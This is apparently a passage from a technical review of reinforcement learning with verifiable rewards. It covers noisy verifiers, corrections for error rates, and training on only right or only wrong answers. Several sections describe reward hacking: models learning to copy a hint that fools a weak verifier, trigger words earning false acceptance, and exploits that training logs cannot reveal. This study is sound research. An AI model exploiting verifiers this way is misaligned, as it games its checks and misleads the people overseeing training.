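The score falls below 0.860 only when the false-negative and false-positive rates are both at least 40%. The grid cannot show which kind of error does more harm, because each error was applied to a whole group at once. A false-negative draw failed every test for every answer, and a false-positive draw passed every test. Either draw alone gave all the code the same reward, which erased the comparison between right and wrong answers, and both together reversed it. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged, and differences between mirrored cells are luck. For instance, rates of 40% and 30% gave 0.895 in one order and 0.875 in the other, which suggests that chance moves a single run by a couple of points.

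J is also 0 in the bottom right corner, but the score there is 0.781, compared with 0.599 for the best scores at 50% in the main experiment. The separate draws reversed the comparison in only a quarter of groups and erased it in another half, while the main experiment reversed it in half. So J does not fully determine the outcome even when errors are random.

Errors in single answers also lowered scores more than errors that affected whole groups. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting, but the difference has a plausible explanation. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing the whole group still produces no update, but rejecting just one answer makes it the group's only negative example, with a GRPO weight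 of −2.65.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the training software can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces the reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

In the earlier example, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. Averaged over the verifier's errors, a right answer then earns exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0. However, this correction requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by a small J makes the rewards very noisy.

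The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It replaces the usual advantage with a weight of FNR for each answer the verifier accepts and FNR − 1 for each answer it rejects. With an FNR of 10%, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A right answer's average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, a wrong answer's average weight is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J. The update therefore works almost entirely by lowering the probability of rejected answers. On average it still points in the same direction as the clean update, because subtracting a baseline of 1 from the clean rewards and multiplying by J also gives 0 and −J.

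Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small model recheck a random sample of the answers the rule rejected. The calculation is the same as for an audit before training, except that it treats every accepted answer as correct.

Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalization. The backward correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so normalizing afterwards would undo it completely.

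With constant error rates, the uncorrected policy gradient for a prompt is on average J times the clean one, so it already points in the right direction. A correction can still change the update's size, noise and balance against the KL penalty. This may be why the gains with real verifiers are small. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' method added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. It helped much more in a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, raising the score from 20.4 to 31.2. But when Zhu and Kang trained on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

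### Errors that repeat

A deterministic verifier with a 20% false-positive rate always accepts some wrong answers and always rejects the rest. The accepted ones earn the same reward as a right answer every time the policy produces them, so the error never averages out.

This changes where training can end up. In the earlier example, 22.5% of answers were right and accepted, and 15% were wrong and accepted. Suppose these verdicts are fixed, and training raises the probabilities of all accepted answers in proportion until no rejected answers remain. The policy's answers are then 60% right and 40% wrong, and it cannot improve because every answer earns the full reward. J has fallen from 0.7 to 0. If the errors had been random, with the same initial J, accuracy could have approached 100%.

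The result could also be much worse than 60%, because training need not preserve the proportions. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which accepted errors take over a growing share of the accepted answers. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a right answer, and a policy that follows the exact gradient. Let s_G be the direction in which to move the weights to make right answers more likely, and let s_H and s_N be the corresponding directions for accepted errors and rejected answers. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share grows exactly when

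(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures a side effect of learning. It is positive if the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. This could happen if an accepted error were an easier version of the same behaviour, such as writing the expected format without doing the work. The term can also be negative, in which case learning the task properly reduces accepted errors. The second term is never negative and increases with q, because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

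In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each, errors become a larger share of accepted answers exactly when the accepted error is more likely than the right answer. Accuracy can still rise as that share grows, because the verifier is also accepting more answers overall. Moya and colleagues simulated a small problem in which the verifier accepted two thirds of the policy's answers at the start. When 10% of those accepted answers were wrong, accuracy rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

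The next experiment trained a language model to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct, down from 30.5%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs.

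Moya and colleagues taught the model this trick before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on correct solutions, then added examples that copied the hint. A final round of fine-tuning used a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. When GRPO began, 39% of the model's answers were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and a smaller share were correct. The experiment is good evidence that training can amplify an existing trick very quickly, since each run sampled only 320 answers, but it provides little evidence about how often a model would find such a trick without being taught it.

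The reported figures imply that J fell from about 0.44 at the start to 0.01 at the end. Correctness collapsed while J was still above zero, which the theory for random errors rules out. A positive J measured before training therefore doesn't guarantee that correctness will hold up when the errors repeat.

### A real test suite with gaps

Zhang studied errors of this kind in a test suite that people use for training and found almost no harm. The experiment compared two sets of runs that differed only in their tests. One set rewarded programs that passed MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the largest acceptable loss (1.5 points) before seeing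 the results.

The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the weaker tests were only 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The gap also stayed within the margin for two other small models.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong (interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others were acceptable programs that the extra tests had rejected by mistake. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was a false positive, so wrong programs were not always competing with correct ones for the reward.

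However, the policy did not learn to produce more false positives. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and their share did not grow when the runs were extended to 800 steps. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. On the problem with the largest persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate test-cheating found none. The programs had ordinary bugs that three tests happened to miss, so training had no general trick to reinforce.

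Training on weaker tests may have done some harm on new problems whose original tests were also weak. On those problems, the models trained on stricter tests finished 1.6 points ahead, but five problems account for 60% of that gap, and it did not clearly recur in the other two models. The main result is better supported, though it covers only small models and short runs.

### Which repeatable errors do harm

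Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to explain why the literature seems contradictory. They call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword or format, and exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. Random errors mostly slow training. Exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger are between the two in severity.

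The clearest evidence comes from experiments, described in the survey, in which Egashira and colleagues added specific false positives to an otherwise accurate arithmetic checker. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the word "python" triggered acceptance and levelled off at 64.3% when the opening word "Certainly" did, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. The harm depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much advantage the trigger gave.

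This fits the contrast between Zhang's result and that of Moya and colleagues. Copying the hint worked on every prompt, and the model already did it often, whereas a bug that three tests miss on one problem gives no advantage on the next. The same reasoning helps explain why models tolerate some large errors. In another experiment from the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, but no behaviour earned the false rewards across questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise.

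Repeated errors can do moderate harm even when they give the model no trick for earning reward. Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as wrong reference answers, which lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points at 100%. They conclude that noisy data is destructive, whereas Plesner and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Gupta and Joshi argue convincingly that both can be right, because Zhu and Kang studied the model's most common mistakes and Plesner and colleagues studied random reversals of the verifier's verdict.

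The distinction between random and repeatable errors does not resolve every disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Random error is safer than repeatable error, but it may still harm training with a particular model and setup.

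False negatives can also recur. The policy then tends to learn to avoid them, in ways that may be harmless or odd. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

### Why training records are not enough

A rising reward is consistent with both a harmless gap in the tests and an exploit that is spreading. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete log of training, even one with every prompt, answer, verdict and weight update, is not enough to tell them apart. Suppose every answer the verifier accepts is right in one world and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. Training uses only the verdicts, so runs with the same starting point and random choices produce identical logs. An alarm based only on the log must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither.

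A correction computed from the training log alone cannot reliably separate the right answers a verifier accepts from the wrong ones. Suppose the verifier accepts two sets of answers, one right and one wrong. The log would be the same if the right set were wrong and the wrong set right, so any correction that suppresses the wrong answers in the first case would suppress the right ones in the second. This also applies to generic restraints such as a KL penalty, which may slow the growth of errors but cannot be guaranteed to spare right answers.

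The proof applies only when there is no information outside the log about which answers are right. Someone who sees the policy answer every problem with "{" can tell that something is wrong, because they know what an answer should look like.

Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really right. They use the results to estimate which direction of weight change makes accepted errors more likely, then move the weights the opposite way. In the main version, they first remove the part of this correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, so any probability taken from accepted errors has to go to right answers. Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO never gives an accepted answer a negative advantage, so the audits are needed to turn these errors into negative examples.

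On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run. The simpler version, which lets the acceptance rate change, ended at about the same level but improved more slowly. After five rounds it had reached 65.6% correctness, compared with 85.0% for the other version.

A few audits helped a lot here because nearly all the errors came from one trick and the audits were never wrong. A policy with many unrelated ways to fool its verifier would probably need more. Occasional checks also worked less well in the survey's account of Egashira and colleagues. With a perfect verifier on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required one on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

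## What correct and incorrect answers each teach under a pass-or-fail reward

Ordinary RLVR learns from right and wrong answers at once. Researchers have also trained models on only one kind, and the results seem to favour training on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found that penalising only mistakes raised accuracy almost as much as GRPO, and preserved variety that rewarding only successes destroyed. But in the simplest form of this training, the two kinds of update are the same on average. The differences therefore come from details of how the training runs, which also affect how far the finding carries over to other models and tasks.

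### Training on one kind of answer at a time

Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of mathematics. They trained it further on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions, sampling eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per batch. The right-only runs used only the right answers, each with an advantage of +1, and the wrong-only runs used only the wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. These runs used no baseline, because the remaining rewards were all equal and subtracting their mean would have made every advantage zero.

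The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of American competition problems, and the last row gives results for a weighted mixture of the two kinds of training.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
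| Right only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, right weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, training only on wrong answers, with no reward for right ones, came within a point of GRPO at pass@1. It also matched the untrained model at pass@256, where training only on right answers lost 5.7 points. The right-only model was already behind the untrained one at four samples per problem. The AIME gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two problems out of 30, so those results are less dramatic than they look.

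Entropy followed the same pattern, falling quickly under right-only training and staying close to its initial level under wrong-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. The right-only model also had the largest share of training problems on which all eight answers were right. It had become very reliable on these problems, but it produced fewer of the alternative answers that help when a problem gets 256 attempts.

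Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers, but they switched this "thinking" mode off for training. With the mode on, the model solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. With it off, the model reached 94.0% after wrong-only training and 93.9% after GRPO, while right-only training made it worse. This is a rather special case because the model already had the ability and training only had to bring it out.

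The mixture in the last row of the table gives each right answer an advantage of +0.1 and each wrong answer −1. It has the best or joint-best MATH score at every k up to 64. However, the comparison has no run that weights right and wrong answers equally. PPO and GRPO differ from the mixture in more than the weights, because they also used a KL penalty, which the single-sign runs did not.

The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings adds a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhu and colleagues write in the abstract that wrong-only training consistently improves on the base model. But according to a third-party summary of the final paper, every method made the Llama model worse, and wrong-only training did the least damage. If the summary is right, only the results for the two Qwen models support the abstract's claim.

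Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declines noticeably if training only on wrong answers continues for hundreds of steps. The mixture did not show this decline, so a small amount of reward for right answers seems to stabilise training. They used pass-or-fail rewards in all their experiments and leave open what happens with graded ones.

### What one update does to the next token

Their explanation for these results starts from the effect of an update on a single token. A model gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score, the *logit* z_v, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The loss used in training multiplies the advantage A by the ratio of the sampled token's current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled. Call the sampled token y and this ratio ρ. Before any clipping, the update moves each logit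 in proportion to

A · ρ · (1 − π_y) for the sampled token

−A · ρ · π_v for every other token

where π is the current probability. At the first step after sampling, ρ is 1.

Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and only A leads to a right answer. The table shows how the three logits change after each possible sample.

| Sampled token | Probability | Right-only update | Wrong-only update |
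|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.3 | (+0.7, −0.6, −0.1) | none |
| B (wrong) | 0.6 | none | (+0.3, −0.4, +0.1) |
| C (wrong) | 0.1 | none | (+0.3, +0.6, −0.9) |
| Average | | (+0.21, −0.18, −0.03) | (+0.21, −0.18, −0.03) |

Rewarding A, the correct answer, lowers the probability of every other answer. Penalising B, a wrong answer, raises every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so A gains three times as much as C because it is three times as likely. Zhu and colleagues see this as the main advantage of training only on wrong answers, because the probability taken from a mistake goes to answers that were already likely under the model. But the update doesn't distinguish right alternatives from wrong ones. Penalising B also raises C, which is wrong, and penalising C raises B more than it raises A.

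The last row is the sum of the updates, each multiplied by the chance of sampling its token. For the first logit, wrong-only training gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21, and right-only training gives the same value, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The other two logits also match. Wrong-only training lowers C's logit on average, although the more common of its two updates raises it.

This equality does not appear in Zhu and colleagues' token-level formulas because they differentiate the probability instead of the ratio, which multiplies each update by an extra factor of π_y. With that factor, the averages in the example would be (+0.063, −0.054, −0.009) for right-only training and (+0.111, −0.138, +0.027) for wrong-only training, so wrong-only training would raise C. The loss they trained with, given in their appendix, divides by the old probability, which removes the factor. Under that loss, a rare wrong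 token gets nearly the largest possible penalty because 1 − π_y is close to 1. The formulas with the extra factor wrongly suggest that the penalty is tiny.

### Why the averages are equal

The same result holds for whole answers and for the weights of a real network. Let p be the probability that the policy solves a given problem. Right-only training moves the weights, on average, in the direction ∇p, which raises the probability of a right answer. Wrong-only training moves them, on average, in the direction −∇(1 − p), which lowers the probability of a wrong answer. These two average updates have the same direction and size because the two probabilities add up to 1.

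With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 gives right-only training and a baseline of 1 gives wrong-only training. Both have the same average update, because a constant baseline does not change it. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* reaches a related result from supervised learning. Its method trains one network on right answers and uses the same network to define an implicit model of the wrong ones. This is equivalent to GRPO when every update uses fresh answers from the current policy.

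Right-only and wrong-only runs end in different places even though their averages are equal. On average, neither kind of answer contains information that the other lacks, so the difference must involve what the average leaves out: the noise of small samples, several updates per batch, clipping, division by length, and the optimiser.

### Where the differences come from

Sampling noise is probably the most important of these. For one sampled answer, right-only training makes an update with probability p and wrong-only training with probability 1 − p. If right and wrong answers produce gradients of similar size, the noise in the update is roughly proportional to those probabilities. Wrong-only training then has about a ninth of the noise of right-only training on a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, and about nine times as much on a problem that it solves 10% of the time. Training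 on both kinds of answer with p as the baseline gives noise of about p(1 − p), which is lower than training on either kind alone. Wrong-only training should therefore do well when the policy is already strong and badly when it is weak.

Noise can also reduce variety. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, and the policy produces each with a probability of 50%. The policy always succeeds, so wrong-only training never updates it. Right-only training has an average update of zero, but each individual update reinforces whichever solution was sampled. A step of size 1 would raise that solution's probability from 50% to 73%, and the other would then be sampled, and so reinforced, less often. Over many steps, the policy can drift towards a single solution without becoming more accurate.

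When the policy never solves a problem, training only on correct answers has no effect. Training only on wrong answers without a baseline lowers the probability of the wrong answers it sampled, which moves probability to other wrong answers. The policy can end up producing strange text, since nothing in the update favours sensible answers.

Several updates per batch add to the difference. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into four, so the policy had changed three times before it learned from the last quarter. With unlimited samples and no clipping, the ratio ρ would correct for this and keep the averages equal. With real batches, a token whose probability has risen since sampling has a ρ above 1, which makes a reward's effect on it stronger, while a token whose probability has fallen has a ρ below 1, which makes a penalty's effect weaker.

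Clipping also treats the two signs differently. With the usual limits, it stops rewarding a token once ρ passes 1.2 and stops penalising it once ρ falls below 0.8. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, but a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens in correct answers, while likely ones can keep gaining probability.

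Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured both effects in ordinary GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four, while average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by less than a point. With four updates, removing clipping raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.067, and a small increase in the upper clipping limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, raised it to 0.539. These runs trained on both correct and incorrect answers, so they do not show how much of the gap between training on only correct answers and training on only incorrect ones comes from clipping.

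Dividing each answer's update by its length makes the average right-only and wrong-only updates differ, even with unlimited samples. The average right-only update then equals the wrong-only one plus ∇E[1/T], where T is the length of an answer and E is the average over the policy's answers. This extra term pushes the policy toward shorter answers, whether or not they are right. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so two updates with the same average but different noise also move the weights differently.

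### How the sign affects entropy

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They argue that likely tokens are sampled most often, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution and penalising them spreads it out. This argument describes a typical update but doesn't account for how often each kind of answer occurs. In the three-token example, rewarding correct answers and penalising incorrect ones both raise entropy, at the same average rate of 0.057 per unit step, because the most likely token is wrong. If B were the right token and A and C were wrong, both would lower entropy at a rate of 0.081.

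An individual update's effect on entropy depends on the token's probability as well as on whether the token is rewarded or penalised. Rewarding B, which has a probability of 0.6, lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy. For C, which has a probability of 0.1, the effects are reversed. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found all four effects when they changed the weights of the most and least likely tokens during training.

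Jin and colleagues still found a very large difference in practice. They trained on tokens with only positive or only negative advantages, using GRPO with four updates per batch. The table gives average single-answer accuracy and pass@64 on five mathematics tests, and on two tests of other skills, LiveCodeBench (programming) and IF-Eval (following instructions).

| Training | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other skills, accuracy | Other skills, pass@64 | Final entropy |
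|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 | – |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 0.018 |
| Right only | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 52.5 | 0.015 |
| Wrong only | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 44.3 | 0.884 |

The mathematics results agree well with Zhu and colleagues' findings. Wrong-only training was close to GRPO in accuracy and better at pass@64, while right-only training ended slightly below the untrained model at pass@64. The other results are less favourable to wrong-only training. It had the highest entropy by far, yet its pass@64 on other skills fell by 11 points, compared with about 3 for right-only training. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO raised accuracy from 3.6% to 12.4%, while wrong-only training left it at 3.6%. High entropy may just mean that the model has become less certain of things it used to do well.

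### Models that need both kinds of answer

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and concluded that RLVR needs both correct and incorrect answers. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues had used, improved when trained on either kind alone, and it improved more with both. Training this model on incorrect answers alone matched DAPO at pass@32 but did not beat it.

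The general-purpose Qwen3-8B-Base failed differently under each kind of training. With right answers only, its reward dropped sharply and later recovered, but by then the model had stopped reasoning and was guessing the final answer. A correct guess earns the full reward, and right-only training doesn't penalise wrong ones. With wrong answers only, the reward fluctuated without improving and some of the output turned into garbled characters. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions. It got worse when trained on only right or only wrong answers but improved when trained on both.

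Answers became shorter under right-only training and longer under wrong-only training. Dividing by length, as described above, would produce this difference, but Tang and colleagues built on DAPO, which averages over tokens instead of answers. The cause is therefore probably something else. They suggest that right-only training favours the most direct successful route, while wrong-only training doesn't favour any particular length.

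Their results also give some support to learning from mistakes. On the distilled model, training only on wrong answers led to a lower training reward than training only on right answers, but better accuracy on held-out problems. Tang and colleagues also counted short word sequences that had not appeared in any earlier answer. Training only on wrong answers produced the most and training only on right answers the fewest, which fits the idea that penalties increase exploration. Some of the new sequences may be garbled text, though, so the count is an imperfect measure of useful exploration.

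Part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues may come from the training setup. Tang and colleagues used batches of 512 with mini-batches of 32, so they made 16 updates per batch, while Zhu and colleagues made four. They also trained for 300 steps, long enough to reach the decline that Zhu and colleagues describe. Both differences would make training on only correct or only incorrect answers look worse, but neither group tested the other's settings.

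### Dependence on what the model can already do

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that wrong-only training works when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of logic puzzle. They tested the models trained on the puzzles on BBH, a broader reasoning test. The table shows accuracy before and after 300 training steps.

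| Model and test | Before | Both | Right only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 43.3 | 34.2 |

On mathematics, training on only correct or only incorrect answers gave Qwen most of the gain it got from training on both. On the puzzles, training on only incorrect answers did not improve either model, while training on only correct answers achieved more than half of the full gain. Entropy also stayed high when Qwen trained on only incorrect puzzle answers, so the policy kept exploring but did not improve.

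The Llama result on mathematics does not fit the proposed rule. Wu and colleagues classify it as a weak match between model and task, yet training only on wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score by 4.4 points, more than training only on right answers did. The result also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' final paper, which reports that every method harmed the same model, although the two studies used different training problems. A simpler reading is that the effect depends on how often the policy succeeds on the problems it trains on. Before training, Llama solved about a third of MATH-500 and under 1% of SynLogic. The BBH score comes from the same run on puzzles, so its fall is not a separate failure.

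A plausible reason for the failure is that the wrong-only update is small. Wu and colleagues masked one kind of answer and kept the other DAPO settings, apparently including the division by the group's standard deviation. If so, on a problem solved 10% of the time, a right answer has a weight of +3 and a wrong one −0.33. The average updates are then no longer equal, because the right-only update is 3∇p, nine times the wrong-only update of 0.33∇p. At a success rate of 1.5%, the factor is 66. Most groups at that rate have no right answer and so produce no update.

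Removing the normalization would probably help only a little. Every wrong answer would then produce an update, as it did for Zhu and colleagues, but when almost every answer is wrong, these updates mostly cancel out or move probability from one mistake to another. A puzzle may have thousands of wrong answers, and ruling out eight of them gives the model little information about the right one, much less than a single correct solution would. Penalties alone can therefore teach the model to find right answers only if it already produces them fairly often.

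### Choosing the weights

The safest default for a training run is to use both correct and incorrect answers, with the group's mean as the baseline. This is less noisy than using either kind alone, and training on both kinds improved every model that Tang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested. In Zhu and colleagues' final paper, however, every method made the Llama model worse, if the third-party summary is right.

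Start with the case of no baseline, in which a right answer has a weight of λ and a wrong one −1. The average update is (1 + λ)∇p, so λ changes only its size and noise. Apart from the size, a fixed λ is the same as a baseline of 1/(1 + λ). Zhu and colleagues' choice of 0.1 corresponds to a baseline of 0.91, which suits a policy that gets about 91% of its answers right. At a success rate of 10% the same choice has more than seven times the noise of right-only training for an update of the same average size. A reasonable setting is

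λ = share of wrong answers / share of right answers

which is 0.33 when three quarters of the answers are right and 3 when one quarter are.

GRPO already makes this adjustment for every problem, because its formula gives the same ratio within each group. Adding the factor of 0.1 to GRPO is therefore a different change from the one Zhu and colleagues tested.

Adding extra weights to GRPO also changes which problems influence training most. Halving the weight of right answers reduces the average update by 45% on a problem with a 10% success rate, but by only 5% on one with a 90% success rate, so training then concentrates on problems that the policy mostly solves. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) shows more generally that existing methods that adjust GRPO's advantages to improve pass@k implicitly maximise a different reward from the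 original one. It is worth working out what that reward is before adopting new weights.

Moderate changes to the relative weight of right and wrong answers seem to help a little. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages for one kind of answer by factors from 0.2 to 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that halving the weight of right answers relative to wrong ones gave the best validation results. Only the relative weight mattered much. On each of the three models Tang and colleagues used, Zhu and colleagues' weighting averaged about a point more than DAPO across five benchmarks. Those scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, so they are all somewhat optimistic.

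Changing the token weights during training may work better than keeping them fixed. Tang and colleagues doubled the advantages of unlikely tokens in correct answers and likely tokens in incorrect ones, then gradually returned them to normal over 200 steps. This beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points. Without the gradual return, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.8% on three mathematics tests instead of 53.2%.

Jin and colleagues adjusted the weight of positive advantages according to entropy. The weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 at each step when entropy is above 0.2, and falls by the same amount when it is below. Compared with GRPO, this raised average accuracy in mathematics from 45.0% to 45.7% and pass@64 from 71.3% to 73.2%, but lowered accuracy on the tests of other skills from 21.1% to 19.4%. The gains are too small to be a strong reason to add another setting.

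The choice of wrong answers to train on may matter as much as how heavily they are weighted. *ResRL* warns that heavier penalties can suppress material that right and wrong answers share, such as a correct setup before a mistake. In an ordinary GRPO group, rewards for right answers offset the penalties on shared steps, but training only on wrong answers removes that offset. The probability of right answers can then fall along with that of wrong ones, which is also a known problem in preference learning.

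*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write well-formatted, coherent answers that reach the wrong conclusion. Training on these answers improved three models across seven benchmarks, while simpler ways of adding wrong answers often did worse than plain reinforcement learning. This is probably because a subtle mistake isolates the step that went wrong, whereas an incoherent answer mostly teaches the model to avoid incoherence.

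### What the logs show when the balance is wrong

When right answers have too much weight, entropy drops early, answers get shorter, and more groups consist entirely of right answers. Training reward looks healthy throughout, but held-out pass@k at large k stalls or falls below the untrained model's while pass@1 is still rising. A sample of the answers may also show that the model has begun to guess, as Qwen3-8B-Base did.

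Too much weight on wrong answers produces the opposite signs: entropy climbs above its starting level, answers get longer, and reward rises slowly or fluctuates. Garbled text appears late. An earlier sign is a growing gap between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and by the training software, which should be nearly equal. Tang and colleagues found that learning from wrong answers widened this gap and that heavier penalties widened it further. Large gaps can make training collapse, so the gap is worth plotting from the start.

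Entropy is useful for spotting a sudden change but unreliable as a target. Jin and colleagues compared it with single-answer accuracy over the course of training and found rank correlations ranging from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench to +0.63 on IF-Eval. Held-out accuracy at the number of samples users will draw is a better guide. A loss at pass@256 may be acceptable if users will see only one answer, but not if a program will check hundreds of attempts and keep one that passes.

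## How graded scores change which answers are pushed down

Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO never reinforces an answer that the verifier marks wrong, because that answer gets the lowest possible score and so can't be above its group's average. A partial-credit reward allows scores between complete failure and complete success, so a wrong answer can score above the average, and GRPO then makes it more likely.

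Zhu and colleagues confined their analysis to pass-or-fail rewards because, as they explain in an appendix, subtracting the mean from a reward model's scores makes an answer's sign depend on the rest of the batch. The same answer can be a positive sample in one batch and a negative sample in another. Their finding that penalising wrong answers can be enough does not carry over directly to graded scores, because someone first has to decide which answers count as wrong.

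### Eight programs that all fail

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one problem and none passes every test. Four pass 10% of the tests, two pass 20%, one passes 40% and one passes 80%. The table shows the advantage of each program under a pass-or-fail reward and under a reward equal to the share of tests passed.

| Tests passed | Programs | Pass or fail, GRPO | Graded, minus the mean | Graded, GRPO | Graded, baseline fixed at 1 |
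|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.65 | −0.90 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.80 |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.65 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 | +0.55 | +2.40 | −0.20 |

The pass-or-fail reward produces no update, because every program scores 0. The graded scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.229, so GRPO reinforces the two highest-scoring programs and penalises the other six. A baseline fixed at 1, the score for full success, penalises all eight.

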